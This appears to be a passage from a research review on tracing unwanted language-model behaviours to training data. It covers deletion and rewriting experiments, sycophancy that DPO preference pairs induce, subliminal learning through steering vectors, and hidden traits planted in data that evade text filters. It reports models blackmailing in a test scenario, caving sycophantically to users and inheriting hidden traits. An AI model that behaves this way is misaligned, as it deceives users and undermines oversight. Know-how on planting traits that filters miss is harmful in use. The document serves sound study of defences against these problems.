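| No deletion | 0 | 6,000 | 18.7% |
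| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |

The judge used the same instructions as before, except for the description of the behaviour, and found nearly all the bad advice. The methods can therefore find a cause that is confined to one recognisable part of the data. Tracing a political lean through ordinary training examples is harder, so this result doesn't prove that the OLMo rankings were correct.

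Filtering with EK-FAC barely improved on random deletion. The 1.8-point gap is roughly the size of the sampling error, since each figure comes from about 800 answers, and that error doesn't account for differences between training runs. However, in Paulo and colleagues' equal mix of good and bad advice, filtering with EK-FAC worked about as well as filtering with WildGuard.

The size of the deletion probably explains part of the difference. Paulo and colleagues deleted only the top 20%, where EK-FAC made few mistakes, while Rosser and Lee deleted half the data, which reaches the uncertain middle of the ranking. But Rosser and Lee's ranking also seems to have been worse. EK-FAC's AUC in the advice mixture was 0.917. If the scores of good and bad examples followed bell curves of equal width, the top half of a ranking with that AUC would be about 84% bad. In Rosser and Lee's test, the top half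 was 71% bad.

Removing the top-ranked examples may leave the behaviour in place because of how the behaviour was measured. Rosser and Lee describe their target only as a set of queries, without the contrast between good and bad answers that Paulo and colleagues used, so examples may have scored highly just for their length or tone. *IF-Guide* (2025), a paper on making language models less toxic, reports that standard influence functions were ineffective at finding harmful training records, and scores individual tokens instead.

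None of this explains why EK-FAC left twice as much misalignment as the activation method after deleting slightly more of the bad examples. EK-FAC may have deleted the less important ones, or the difference may be due to chance in retraining. Rosser and Lee give only one result per method.

### Redundancy

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, which training sets to the mean of the data, and the unwanted behaviour appears whenever $\theta$ is above 1. If the data are 0, 0, 4, 4, then $\theta = 2$. Deleting one 4 lowers $\theta$ to 1.33, so the behaviour remains. Deleting both lowers $\theta$ to 0, and the behaviour stops.

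An auditor who deleted each of the two 4s separately would see the behaviour remain each time, and might wrongly rule out both. Deleting a random number also leaves the behaviour in place, so even a perfect ranking would score no better than chance on a test that deletes only one number.

The same thing can happen with large deletions. With 1,000 zeros and 1,000 fours, deleting 200 fours, or 10% of the data, lowers $\theta$ from 2 to 1.78. Deleting 500 fours, or 25%, lowers it to 1.33. The behaviour continues until 667 fours, a third of the dataset, are gone. Both deletion sizes that Rosser and Lee tried would fail here, even though the ranking is perfect and half the examples cause the behaviour.

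However, $\theta$ itself falls after each of these deletions, while random deletions leave it at about 2 on average. An auditor should therefore track a graded quantity, such as the log-probability of the unwanted answer, as well as how often the behaviour occurs. This quantity can show that a ranking is informative before the behaviour disappears.

As in the earlier examples with this model, influence scores underestimate the effect of deleting the whole group. They predict that deleting both fours will lower $\theta$ to 1, but $\theta$ falls to 0. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of deletions even in logistic regression, especially when the number of weights is about equal to or greater than the number of training examples. Fine-tuned language models usually have far more weights than training examples.

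### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

A behaviour can survive the removal of the top-ranked examples when thousands of others in the dataset teach the same thing. Blank and colleagues documented a case in the preference data for OLMo 3 7B. They asked the model 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research had proved the answer wrong. The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

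Almost none of the 260,000 preference pairs resemble this behaviour. Only 4% have more than one turn, and a text search found 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In those 11, both answers do what the user asks, and the accepted one is simply better written or more complete. Accepted answers were also no more likely to agree with the user in general. A judge model classified 5.9% of them as endorsing the user's stance, compared with 6.4% of rejected answers.

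The cause seems to be how Ai2 built the pairs. For almost half of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the accepted answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. This produces a useful difference in quality, but Qwen3-32B is also 22.5 times as likely to give in when a user challenges it.

DPO makes the model prefer whatever distinguishes accepted answers from rejected ones. Write $p_C$ for the model that wrote all the accepted answers and $p_R$ for the one that wrote all the rejected answers. The reward that best explains the labels is then

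$$\ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}.$$

An answer $y$ gets a high reward if the first model is more likely to write it than the second is. Every pair can therefore teach the student a little about how the two models differ, including differences that aren't visible in that pair.

Blank and colleagues tested this explanation by training 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for about 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Training on only the pairs from the two Qwen models raised the student's rate from 12% before DPO to 35%. When they swapped the accepted and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6% instead. Supervised fine-tuning on the accepted answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast between the answers matters.

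They also looked for a subset of pairs that contributed more to the behaviour than the rest. They scored each pair by whether a system prompt describing the behaviour raised the probability of the accepted answer more than that of the rejected one. With OLMo's usual DPO settings, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced no more sycophancy than training on a random 25,000. The scoring method worked on an older preference dataset, so the problem is probably the data rather than the method.

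Sycophancy rose with the number of randomly chosen training pairs and reached the level of the released DPO model at about 75,000. A developer could therefore delete more than 70% of the dataset at random without reducing sycophancy. This helps explain why deleting the 60,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest had failed to reduce it.

Ranking individual pairs hides the cause of this behaviour. An auditor would learn more by checking which models wrote the accepted and rejected answers, and the developer could then use teachers with similar sycophancy rates. This requires knowing which model wrote each answer, and a dataset may not record that.

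### Traits learned before fine-tuning

Rosser and Lee also trained their model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the seven behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and the both-sides answers. Bold text and validating feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase. Programming exercises seem unlikely to teach a model liberal views, so the model probably had these tendencies already and learned from the exercises to answer questions the way an assistant does.

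Part of the difference between the two models may therefore come from how often they answered the question, rather than from the behaviours themselves. The mid-trained model couldn't show a political lean when it didn't answer a political question, and its replies were often off topic. Only 14.5% of them counted as usable assistant answers.

Rosser and Lee checked this by starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," and, separately, by counting only the usable replies. For some behaviours, these adjustments closed the gap with the fine-tuned model. Gaps remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, which were also the three behaviours that the coding problems had produced less strongly.

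In another check, they cut off the released OLMo 3 model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model also showed most of the behaviours, which suggests that fine-tuning had only made them more likely. Validating feelings and refusing requests seemed to be new. An auditor who has the starting model can run checks like these without retraining, and should do so before blaming the fine-tuning data.

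But a behaviour that fine-tuning teaches can still persist after the top-ranked examples are deleted, as validating feelings seems to have done. Rosser and Lee also repeated part of the experiment from the pre-trained model, skipping mid-training and training for four times as long. Deleting examples then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings at 10%, though still less well than they expected. Some of the improvement may have come from general damage to the models, because those that showed less of a behaviour were often worse assistants too.

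Whether a trait predates a training stage can also depend on how the auditor measures it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of three open models, including OLMo 3 7B. Averaged over the models, sycophancy was about as high after SFT as in the finished model. The scores for OLMo 3 7B were:

| Test | Before SFT | After SFT | After DPO |
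|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct maths or medical answer | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Flattering users who ask for advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |

Yang and colleagues found that DPO added only two to four points on each test, whereas Blank and colleagues found that it more than doubled sycophantic agreement. Both results can be right because the tests differed. Yang and colleagues used increasingly elaborate rebuttals, ending with citations, and the model already gave in to most of these before DPO. Blank and colleagues used one short challenge, which left much more room for an increase. An auditor would therefore suspect the SFT or pre-training data after testing with the elaborate rebuttals, but the preference pairs after testing with the short challenge.

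*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* (2026) finds that the mix of pre-training data also affects how much emergent misalignment a model later develops. It finds that misalignment appears more readily when the fine-tuning and test prompts have a similar structure, so the same harmful examples can have different effects in different settings.

### Traits that come as a bundle

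Rosser and Lee suspect that many of the behaviours they studied belong to an assistant character that the model had already learned. Suppose the model learned from text in which assistants who explain code patiently also tend to give both sides of an argument. Fine-tuning it on patient explanations of code would then strengthen that character and make the model more likely to give both sides. Deleting every example that presents both sides would not prevent this, because the coding examples would still strengthen the character.

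If a model learns traits as a bundle, the examples that cause a behaviour may not show that behaviour, and a judge that searches for it will then delete the wrong examples. This differs from simple redundancy, where many examples teach the same behaviour directly. Wang and colleagues' "toxic persona" may be a harmful case of such a bundle.

Bundling would explain why the behaviours in Rosser and Lee's experiments often fell together, when the model became a worse assistant overall. But a faint signal in every coding problem could produce the same pattern, and they acknowledge they haven't ruled this out. They lean towards the assistant character as the explanation, partly because OLMo 3's mid-training already included Tülu 3, a collection of assistant data that Ai2 reused in the SFT dataset. A more direct test would be to fine-tune several starting models on the same data. If the behaviours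 differed with the starting model, that would favour the assistant character.

### Objections to Rosser and Lee

One reader called the post's title mildly misleading but welcomed experimental support for something practitioners already suspected. Someone replying for the authors agreed that the work doesn't apply to filtering pre-training data, and said they associate "data filtering" with post-training. The title is too broad even for post-training, since filtering removed all the misalignment in Rosser and Lee's own test with financial advice.

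Another reader pointed out that much of OLMo's mid-training data resembles its SFT data, so the starting model had already been through something close to fine-tuning. The researchers agreed, and said this was why they had rerun some of the main experiments from the pre-trained model. The rerun only partly answers the objection, because it covered deletions for just two behaviours.

Rosser and Lee caution that they used a LoRA and a 1% sample of the dataset to save compute. Only 49% of their fine-tuned model's replies counted as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the version Ai2 released. A short training run may mostly bring out behaviours the model already has, while training on the full dataset might teach it new ones that an auditor could trace to particular examples.

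A reader also challenged the bold-text result after attempting a quick replication with an AI model's help. The reader found that removing bold markup reduced bold answers when the removal covered the right data. The reader believed that Rosser and Lee had changed only the coding examples, although their post describes removing the markup from the training data as a whole. The replication also did not reproduce the large initial difference between the two models. The reader measured bold text in 69% of the starting model's answers, against 29% in the original experiment, and suggested that different test questions might be the reason. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the bold-text result is weak evidence that editing the data doesn't work.

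### Rewriting the answers

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* suggests that a ranking can be useful even when deleting its top examples has no effect. The researchers studied abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as how long before AI takes over the world. In four open models with one to seven billion weights, they used EK-FAC to find the examples that should most strengthen or most weaken abstention.

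Deleting the top-ranked examples or doubling their weight had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Trying other weights did not help. But keeping the prompts and replacing the answers with abstentions made the models abstain more, while replacing them with direct answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting the same number of random examples.

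They then repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The table gives safety scores on two tests of harmful requests, where higher is safer. "Influence" means the examples that EK-FAC ranked as strengthening refusal most:

| Change to the examples | Selected by | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Deleted | Influence | 0.784 | 0.825 |
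| Deleted | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | Influence | 0.779 | 0.816 |
| Weight doubled | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 |
| Answers replaced with refusals | Influence | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Answers replaced with refusals | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Answers replaced with compliance | Influence | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Answers replaced with compliance | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 |

Rewriting an example to teach the opposite is a stronger intervention than deleting it, because it removes the example's effect and adds an opposing one. Suppose the behaviour depends on the mean of the training data, and the data are 0, 0, 4, 4. Deleting one 4 lowers the mean from 2 to 1.33 and leaves the behaviour in place, while changing that 4 to −4 lowers the mean to 0 and removes the behaviour.

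For the same reason, a successful rewrite doesn't show that the original examples caused the behaviour. Teaching a model to comply with harmful requests makes it less safe whichever examples are rewritten. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples this way reduced safety almost as much as rewriting the influential ones. The ranking made a clearer difference on HarmBench, and when the new answers were refusals. An auditor can report a successful rewrite as evidence for a remedy, but needs other evidence to identify the cause.

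The remedy can also have side effects. After the researchers replaced the influential answers with refusals, the model's score on XSTest, which they used to detect unnecessary refusals, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. They attribute the drop to the model refusing harmless requests, but the score fell to the same level when the new answers were compliant, so it must also reflect something other than excessive refusal.

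The ranking seemed to pick out examples with room for change. For comparison, the researchers selected examples whose activations most strongly represented unanswerable questions. Rewriting these to weaken abstention worked about as well as rewriting the influential examples, but rewriting them to strengthen it was much less effective, probably because many already contained abstentions. Rewriting also requires an obvious opposite answer. A developer can replace compliance with a refusal, but to rewrite a politically slanted answer they would first have to decide what a neutral one looks like.

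## Can attribution find harmful examples that look harmless?

Attribution has found such examples in one laboratory test, but the data made the task unusually easy. Other experiments help explain why the task is hard. They also suggest that an auditor can sometimes identify which part of a dataset matters, or what trait it carries, without being able to rank individual examples.

The case for using attribution instead of reading the examples is strongest when harmful examples look harmless. A keyword search or a judge can't detect a trait that doesn't show in the text, but a gradient can still capture the example's effect on the model.

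Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda similarly say in *GhostBusters*, a November 2026 post, that judges can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that the problem becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those sequences, it developed a preference for owls too. According to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, the researchers kept only text that followed a tight template and removed every explicit reference to the preference. The effect also occurred with more serious traits, including some linked to misalignment. The paper had appeared in *Nature*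 by mid-April 2026, according to an editor's note on Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*.

An auditor who read the student's training data would see only numbers. A BM25 search would find no mention of owls, and a judge asked which sequences showed a love of owls could only guess.

Subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and the student start from the same weights, so an auditor can check for it by fine-tuning an unrelated model on the same data. If that model also picks up the trait, the cause is probably something in the meaning of the text rather than subliminal learning. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the second model may just be worse at learning the trait.

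### The steering-vector explanation

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how numbers can carry a preference for an animal. A steering vector is a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The paper claims that the instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers.

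They repeated Cloud and colleagues' design with two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. The teacher had a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) such as "You love cats." They trained the student with LoRA on 10,000 of the teacher's filtered outputs, then asked it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

To measure what the instruction did to the teacher, they ran the original model on the same prompts with the trait instruction and with a neutral one, and averaged the difference in activations:

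$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \operatorname{mean}_x \left[ a_0(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - a_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) \right].$$

To measure what fine-tuning did to the student, they compared it with the original model, using the neutral instruction for both:

$$v_{\text{student}} = \operatorname{mean}_x \left[ a_1(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - a_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) \right].$$

Here $a_0$ is the original model's activation, $a_1$ is the student's, $s$ is the system prompt and $x$ is the user's prompt. The two vectors became closely aligned during training, even though the student was never instructed to love cats. For students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction, the cosine with $v_{\text{teacher}}$ stayed at about 0.1.

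Blank and colleagues intervened on the vector to test whether it causes the preference, since alignment alone would not prove this. When they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, but left the instruction in place, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model produced the preference without any fine-tuning. Resetting the student's activations along $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model's values removed more than half of the student's preference. These results are good evidence that the preference is transmitted mainly through the vector, though the last one does not rule out other routes.

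The explanation depends on a steering vector affecting everything the model writes. A vector that makes the model favour cats also slightly shifts which numbers it produces. A student with the same starting weights can predict those numbers better by learning the same vector, and so acquires the preference for cats. A different model represents cats with a different vector, so training on the numbers does not teach it the preference. In line with this, adding a model's own trait vector usually made it better at predicting text it had written with that trait, while OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

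It also explains why some preferences transfer and others don't. Across 16 animals, how well a steering vector worked on Qwen correlated at 0.75 with how much of the preference a student learned. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students did not learn those preferences. The peacock vector worked well, but the student showed no preference after two passes through the data and needed ten to learn it. An auditor who tests suspicious data with a short training run could therefore miss the effect.

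### Why single examples are hard to rank

According to Blank and colleagues, gradients on data from a steered teacher have a small but consistent component along the steering direction. This component is large enough to affect training, but it may be far too small to use for ranking examples.

Suppose that along this direction, gradients average 0 for ordinary examples and 0.03 for the teacher's examples, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If both follow bell curves, a random example from the teacher ranks above a random ordinary one 50.8% of the time, barely better than chance. But over 10,000 of the teacher's examples, the 0.03 averages add up to 300, while independent noise typically adds up to only 100, so the dataset as a whole has a clear effect even though no single example looks unusual.

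The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. In these experiments, plain gradient descent did not teach the student the vector because a small fraction of the LoRA weights had very large gradients, which drowned out the consistent component. Adam prevents this by scaling down the steps for those weights. The same large gradients could dominate TracIn's dot product, so an auditor might do better with a score that adjusts for Adam, as LESS does. Blank and colleagues were studying the mechanism and did not compare attribution methods.

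The preference transferred subliminally only with low-rank training such as LoRA, which also limits how widely the result applies. When the researchers trained all the weights, students learned steering vectors more weakly and less consistently.

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Developers often fine-tune models on another model's answers, which is called distillation, and can accidentally pass on unwanted traits. Rosser and colleagues cite work by Conmy in which negative emotion, blackmail in a test scenario and political censorship all passed from one model to another. The behaviour could still transfer after Conmy removed the examples that obviously showed it.

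But students don't always inherit a teacher's traits. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 76 pairs of questions, each matching a question that is politically sensitive in China with a control. Its censorship score was 45 points higher on the sensitive questions. Models trained on its answers improved at financial reasoning but were no more censored than the American model they started from. Perhaps the result differs from Conmy's because narrow financial data give a student few opportunities to learn how its teacher handles politics. The study comes from CTGT, a company that markets its technology to the finance industry, so independent replication would be useful.

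A team at Google DeepMind investigated why filtering fails, using three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT:

- negative emotion, which a judge model scored from 0 to 10 after the researchers repeatedly told the model it was wrong
- date confusion, the share of answers that doubted it was really 2026, measured on 800 prompts to summarise documents from that year
- blackmail, the share of runs in a highly contrived scenario in which the model blackmailed someone.

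Instead of deleting examples, the researchers varied which model wrote the answers. They fine-tuned the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, each time with answers from a different source. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not with OLMo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, or with answers from two other non-Gemini models. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which model answered them.

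The team had started with seven possible explanations for why a trait survives filtering:

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild signs of the trait slip past the filter | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unlikely, because teacher and student had different starting weights |
| The model learns that it is Gemini and adopts what pre-training taught it about Gemini | Unlikely in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
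| The remaining answers still imply an assistant with the trait | Still possible |
| The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on pre-training | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
| Certain prompts cause the trait, whoever answers them | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail |
| Pre-training fixes the trait permanently | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail |

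The two leading explanations, faint signs of the trait and a broader character, are as hard to tell apart here as in Rosser and Lee's experiments. When the researchers mixed Gemini's answers with OLMo's at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the answers. They take this as mild support for a broader character, but many faint signs would also produce a smooth rise.

### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

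The researchers then changed only some of the answers. For date confusion, they chose the 734 prompts for which Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date, about 7% of the data:

| Prompts with date mentions | All other prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | OLMo's answers | Yes |
| OLMo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes |
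| Deleted | OLMo's answers | No |

Gemini's answers to these prompts contributed almost nothing under the definition used so far, which compares training with and without a group of examples. But replacing those answers removed the behaviour. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same 734 examples and both be right about the comparison they made, so an audit report has to state which comparison it used.

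Replacing an answer is a stronger intervention than deleting it, as in the abstention experiments, but that alone would not explain why replacing 7% of the answers removed the behaviour. It also matters which answers the researchers replaced. OLMo's answers gave the student direct examples of how to handle dates. When the researchers deleted those prompts, the student had no such examples and seems to have followed habits it learned from the rest of Gemini's answers.

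The same pattern held for blackmail, with 540 prompts where either model's answer involved role-play. The researchers think that Gemini often blackmails because it tends to role-play, and that the student inherits this tendency. A judge told to look for threats or coercion would have little reason to flag ordinary role-play.

Many other groups of answers also affected blackmail. In one run, the researchers used Gemini's answers for 89 prompts, fewer than 1%, and OLMo's for the rest, which was enough to make blackmail more common. The 89 prompts came from a safety dataset, and at least one of the models had refused each of them. For date confusion, though, only the date mentions had a larger effect than a random mixture would have, out of all the groups the researchers tried.

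The team argues that replacement is better suited to causes spread across a dataset than ordinary attribution, which usually estimates the effect of removing a little data. Replacement also keeps the prompts the same. But the researchers chose most of their groups by guessing what might matter, and they still don't know which examples or features transfer the traits. They describe the results as preliminary.

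### GhostBusters

Rosser and colleagues used attribution to choose which examples to replace. Planted traits have survived filters that work on a dataset's text. Datasets with planted traits are a convenient test because the experimenter knows the cause.

The results below come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a humorous summary that a language model wrote, so they are less reliable than figures taken directly from the researchers. According to Barlark, the planted trait was a liking for Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Each affected answer had a clean twin, an answer to the same prompt without the hidden influence. The researchers replaced 1% of the affected answers with their twins, retrained the model, and measured how often it mentioned the planted subject:

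| Method for choosing the answers | Mention rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| Random | 61% |
| LLM judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, did much better than the judge. This is the best evidence so far that attribution can find something reading misses. SwapMagic, the researchers' own method, did slightly better than MAGIC.

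A method designed for replacement can choose different examples from one designed for deletion. Replacing an answer $z$ with its twin $z'$ takes away the weight on $z$ and gives it to $z'$, so the predicted change in behaviour is

$$I(z') - I(z),$$

where $I$ is the influence score. Suppose one answer scores 3 and its twin scores 2, while another scores 2 and its twin scores −2. Deletion favours the first answer, with a predicted change of −3 against −2. Replacement favours the second, with a predicted change of −4 against −1. Replacement also generally worked better than deletion in these experiments. Part of the benefit came simply from adding clean data, since replacing answers at random helped too.

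It is surprising that 1% of the answers could account for half of the effect, because replacing 1% should have lowered the rate by less than a point if every answer contributed equally. Some answers may matter far more than others. But MAGIC's scores apply to one training run. If the researchers retrained with the same starting weights and order of examples, some of the chosen answers may have mattered only in that run. Retraining with several new seeds would show how much of the reduction remains.

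### Naming an unknown trait

An auditor using MAGIC has to know which behaviour to trace. Rosser and colleagues also tried to discover the trait with GradDiff, a method that uses differences in gradients and gets no description of what to look for. For the four subjects, it labelled the patterns it found as British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. ActDiff, the corresponding method for activations, gave labels that were less clearly connected to the subjects.

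These labels are easy to match to the planted subjects if you already know what the subjects are. An auditor who saw only "British spelling" might reasonably conclude that the teacher wrote British English, and never test the model's opinion of the United Kingdom. A fairer test would mix in labels from clean datasets, show them all to people who did not know the planted subjects, and ask those people to predict how the model's behaviour had changed.

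The labels also suggest that the text contained some clues. Someone who already suspected a liking for the United Kingdom could count British spellings without computing a gradient, and the judge did slightly better than random selection. These data are therefore easier for a reader to check than the number sequences, in which nobody has found a visible trace of the animal.

According to Barlark, the researchers call their test an unrealistically favourable substitute for the real problem, because the effects of changing the data are unusually easy to estimate. Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student. An auditor of a real dataset would rarely have a matching clean answer for every suspect one. The methods were also slow and expensive, and the researchers' preliminary attempts in more realistic settings gave negative results.

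## What happens to cost and accuracy as models and datasets grow?

Scoring a fine-tuning dataset is feasible for models with several billion weights, and the compute required grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model and of the dataset. Accuracy is the harder problem, because the methods that scale best to large models tend to be the worst at predicting how deleting examples will change the model, and checking a ranking by retraining can easily take more compute than producing it.

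The computation an audit needs can grow with the number of weights in the model, the number of examples in the dataset, and the number of behaviours the auditor wants to trace. Computing a gradient for every example takes about as much computation as training on the dataset once, so doubling both the model's size and the number of examples roughly quadruples the computation. How much computation each extra behaviour adds depends on the method.

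### Storing the gradients

A full gradient for a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 GB per training example, at two bytes per number. Storing the gradients of 25,000 examples would take 350 TB, and storing those of the 378,341 preference pairs used to fine-tune OLMo 2 7B would take about 5,300 TB.

Random projection to 65,536 four-byte numbers reduces each gradient to 262 KB, so storing gradients for 25,000 examples takes about 6.6 GB, and storing them for the 378,341 preference pairs takes about 99 GB. The projection error barely grows with the dataset. The highest cosine with the target expected by chance is about 0.016 among 25,000 unrelated examples and about 0.018 among 378,341.

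An auditor can also compute each gradient, score it and discard it. This needs almost no storage and no compression, but the auditor has to compute all the gradients again for each new complaint.

### What scoring costs

The two studies with the largest removal tests on OLMo models reported these costs for scoring (H100s and H200s are Nvidia data-centre GPUs):

| Method | Data scored | Reported cost |
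|---|---|---|
| Probe | 378,341 DPO pairs | 12 H100-hours, about $30 |
| LESS | 378,341 DPO pairs | 128 H100-hours, about $320 |
| LLM judge | 378,341 DPO pairs | $500 in API fees |
| EK-FAC | 25,000 SFT examples | About 2 hours on eight H200s |

The first three figures come from *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which reports that the probe costs a tenth as much as the alternatives "once the probe is trained". That comparison excludes the cost of choosing the probe's 150 prompts. To choose them, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers to each of 8,000 candidates, with and without a formatting instruction, from the models before and after DPO. GPT-5-mini then scored all 3.2 million answers. At the price per answer implied by the $500 figure, the scoring alone would have cost about $2,100.

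LESS used the same 150 prompts, so it shares this overhead. The LLM judge needs only a written description of the behaviour, so it could use the fewest resources of the three when investigating a single complaint. But an auditor could probably manage with far fewer prompts, especially if users had already supplied some that trigger the behaviour.

The EK-FAC figure comes from Rosser and Lee, who report that EK-FAC used the most GPU-hours of their methods. The figure works out at 2.3 GPU-seconds per example, compared with 1.2 per pair for LESS. The two are not directly comparable because Rosser and Lee's examples could be up to 8,192 tokens long and the hardware was different.

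### Costs paid once and costs paid per behaviour

An auditor who stores the training gradients has to compute them only once. Tracing each new behaviour then requires only its own target gradient and a set of dot products. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, which traces the abilities of OLMo 3 7B to its pre-training data. Computing gradients for 5.68 million documents took 20,000 GPU-hours, while the target gradients for six benchmarks took 20 in total.

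With probes, the auditor runs the model on the training data once, stores the activations, and can then compare them with any number of trait directions. Most of the extra work for each new trait is finding its direction.

A judge has to reread the dataset for every new description. Tracing seven behaviours through the DPO data one at a time would cost $3,500, although the judge could score several in a single prompt. EK-FAC has to approximate the Hessian only once per model, but the auditor has to recompute the training gradients for each new behaviour unless they have been stored. MAGIC needs a new pass back through the whole training run for each behaviour.

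### Retraining to check the result

The retraining check is usually the part that multiplies. Suppose an auditor traces $B$ behaviours, retrains $n$ models without the top-ranked examples for each, and retrains $m$ models without random examples. The total cost is

$$C = C_{\text{index}} + B\,(C_{\text{target}} + n\,C_{\text{train}}) + m\,C_{\text{train}},$$

where $C_{\text{index}}$ is the cost of computing the training gradients, $C_{\text{target}}$ that of one target gradient, and $C_{\text{train}}$ that of one training run. The random deletions appear only once because the auditor can test the same $m$ models for every behaviour, provided the deletions are the same size.

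Testing seven behaviours with three retrained models each, plus 19 models retrained after random deletions, takes 40 training runs. If each run takes about as much compute as calculating the gradients, retraining accounts for about 40/41 of the total compute.

Neither study in the table gives a total for retraining, but we can roughly estimate one for the DPO experiment. Four rankings (including the random one), three sizes and two interventions make 24 reruns of DPO. DPO computes a gradient for every pair, as LESS does, so a rerun might take about as long, or 128 H100-hours. The 24 reruns would then take about 3,000 H100-hours and cost $7,700, compared with $850 for all three sets of scores. If LESS computed each gradient at four checkpoints, the most it can use, a rerun might cost only a quarter as much, but retraining would still be the larger expense.

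Rosser and Lee scaled down their training, but producing a single curve of results for increasingly large deletions still took more than two hours, so they did this for only one behaviour and one ranking method.

Matlin and colleagues used 20,000 GPU-hours for scoring but only 6,000 for checking, because they did not retrain the model. Repeating the pre-training of a seven-billion-parameter model for each test was infeasible, so they used unlearning, which trains the finished model to do worse on chosen documents. However, a model that has unlearned a document may differ from one that never saw it.

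### Tools for larger runs

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues showed that influence functions could be used on large language models by applying them to one with 52 billion parameters. Much of the work since then has focused on handling more training data and more queries.

LoGra, which Choe and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids ever computing the full gradient. For one weight matrix, the gradient is a sum over tokens of products $b_t a_t^\top$, where $a_t$ is the layer's input and $b_t$ is the gradient with respect to its output. If $P$ and $Q$ are small projection matrices, then

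$$P \left( \sum_t b_t a_t^\top \right) Q^\top = \sum_t (P b_t)(Q a_t)^\top.$$

The computer can therefore shorten the two vectors before multiplying them. If each has 4,096 entries and the projection cuts it to 16, the product has 256 numbers instead of almost 17 million. Choe and colleagues applied LoGra to Llama 3 8B and a dataset of one billion tokens.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* presents TrackStar, a method that combines projection with a curvature correction and scales every gradient to the same length. The paper uses TrackStar to search more than 160 billion tokens of an eight-billion-weight model's pre-training data.

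*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that includes TrackStar, EK-FAC, SOURCE and MAGIC. The library can collect gradients while a model trains, which adds an estimated 17% to the running time. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, it handled models with up to 72 billion weights using the gradient dot product and up to 14 billion using EK-FAC. The best alternative library in the comparison reached 32 billion with the gradient dot product and the same 14 billion with EK-FAC.

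Bergson also offers a way to run MAGIC with less computation but more storage. The original version stores few training states and repeatedly recomputes the rest, so its computation grows as $N \log N$ for $N$ training steps. Bergson's option stores about $\sqrt{N}$ states, and its computation grows only as $N$. For 990 steps, it stores roughly 31 states instead of about ten.

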